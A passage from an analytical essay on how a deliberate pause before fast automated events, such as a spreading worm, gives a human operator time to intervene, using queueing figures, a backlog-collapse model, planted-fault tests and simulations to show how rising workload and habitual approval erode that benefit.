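where the load is the share of time she is busy. At 50 per cent load, the average is eight minutes. At 80 per cent it is 20, because most alerts now have to wait for others. The extra work has used up 12 minutes of a 15-minute pause, so the usable gain is three minutes.

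The table uses the worm's deadlines of five minutes without the pause and 20 minutes with it. Without the pause and at 50 per cent load, the operator would intervene in time in 46 per cent of cases.

| Load | Alerts an hour | Average response | Usable gain from the pause | Chance of acting in time with the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 8 minutes | 15 minutes | 92% |
| 65% | 9.75 | 11.4 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 83% |
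| 80% | 12 | 20 minutes | 3 minutes | 63% |
| 90% | 13.5 | 40 minutes | −17 minutes | 39% |

At 80 per cent load, the pause seems almost worthless judged by the average alone, but the operator is still in time more often than she was without it. Her chance of being in time falls back to 46 per cent only when the load reaches 87.5 per cent. The average makes the pause look worse because the few alerts that wait an hour or more count heavily in it, whereas her chance of being in time is affected equally by every missed deadline, whether by a minute or an hour. Researchers should therefore report both the average and the chance of being in time.

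The loss also depends on how much the time needed to handle each alert varies. If every alert took exactly four minutes, raising the load from 50 to 80 per cent would lengthen the average response from 6 to 12 minutes instead of from 8 to 20.

The company could keep most of the extra time by letting urgent alerts jump the queue. At 80 per cent load, a rare urgent alert would wait only for the operator to finish her current task. Handling it, including the wait, would take 7.2 minutes on average, compared with six minutes at 50 per cent load. This works only if the software can tell which alerts are urgent, and the first sign of a new kind of worm may look like a routine fault.

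### How a backlog gets out of control

In the queue example, the operator works at the same speed however many alerts are waiting. In *Disaster Dynamics* (2002), Rudolph and Repenning drop this assumption. They use a system dynamics model, which tracks how quantities build up, drain away and affect one another. The quantity they track is the number of interruptions a team still has to deal with.

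A growing backlog puts people under stress. Moderate stress makes them work faster, so the backlog shrinks again. Too much stress makes them slower, so the backlog grows and causes more stress. The tipping point is the backlog at which they can only just keep up with new interruptions. Once the backlog exceeds it, they fall further and further behind, even if none of the interruptions is serious or unusual. Rudolph and Repenning based the model on case studies of disasters, including the collision of two airliners at Tenerife in 1977.

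In a simplified version that leaves out the stage at which stress makes her faster, our operator clears 15 alerts an hour as long as she has no more than ten outstanding. Each one beyond ten slows her by half an alert an hour, because people keep asking her about it. With 12 new alerts an hour, the tipping point is 16 outstanding alerts, where her speed has dropped to 12 an hour.

At 80 per cent load, the operator has about four alerts outstanding on average. If a fault sets off 11 more at once, she has 15 and gets back to normal in between five and six hours. If it sets off 13, she has 17, which grows to 36 six hours later, and she never catches up. At 50 per cent load, the tipping point would be 25, and she would clear the same burst of 13 in under two hours. By filling her idle time, the manager made her slower on an ordinary day and also made a much smaller burst enough to leave her permanently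 behind.

A slowdown can itself cause such a burst if every system it stops sends an alert. Designers could prevent this by combining the alerts into one message.

Someone could also help her recover by halving the number of new alerts, for example by sending half of them to a colleague. This would raise the tipping point to 28. Without help, her backlog reaches that level about five hours after the burst of 13, and from then on halving the new alerts is no longer enough.

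These numbers are invented, and how sharply stress slows real operators is an open question. In Rudolph and Repenning's model, collapse follows if stress first helps people and then hinders them, but the model doesn't measure when it happens. They also suggest that when interruptions pile up, people may do best to follow their existing routines without stopping to question them. That would keep the backlog down, but it can also lead an engineer to approve a faulty update, so an overloaded operator may have to accept either worse decisions or later ones.

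### Testing whether the benefit lasts

To find out whether operators take longer to respond after months with the slowdown, researchers have to time them at the start and again later. If response times vary as much as assumed for the worm, they would need about 90 timed responses in each period to have a good chance of detecting an increase in the median from 10 to 14 minutes. Real incidents are too rare to provide that many, so the company would need unannounced drills. Drilling the same operators too often would keep them unusually alert, so it might be better to spread the drills over many operators than to test a few people every week.

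To detect habitual approval, the company can plant harmless faults in the updates and count how many get through. With 20 planted faults, an engineer who usually misses 8 per cent of faults has a 7 per cent chance of missing four or more, while one who usually misses 30 per cent has an 89 per cent chance. Four misses would be a fair sign that something has changed. Response times also help, since nobody can review a large update in ten seconds.

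A simulation can show what managers might do with the time a pause frees up. In a version of the queue example, the manager raises the operator's load by five percentage points each month until a real incident gets past her. After six months, her load has risen from 50 to 80 per cent. With two real incidents a year, there is about an 81 per cent chance that none has got past her by then, in which case the manager has no reason to stop. After eight months, her load is 90 per cent, and there is still a 67 per cent chance that none has got past her. At that load, she is less likely to act in time than she was before the company introduced the pause.

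A simulation that keeps the load fixed at 50 per cent would not capture this effect. Researchers should run the simulation both with a fixed load and with a manager who can take on more work, to see how much of the benefit depends on her not filling her idle time. They could also test a simple remedy, such as capping her load at 65 per cent.

The share of the usable time that remains is

(G − increase in R caused by the slowdown) / G

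where G is the usable time gained at the start and R is the time required. The drivers with ten seconds instead of five kept 73 per cent by this measure, and the operator whose load rose to 80 per cent kept 20 per cent. Only the increase that the slowdown causes should count. If a similar team without the pause also became four minutes slower, because the company had grown, then the pause accounts for eight of the operator's 12 lost minutes, and 47 per cent of its benefit remains.

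The measure can't detect habitual approval. An engineer who approves every update within ten seconds would score more than 100 per cent, so researchers should always report her score together with the share of planted faults she catches.
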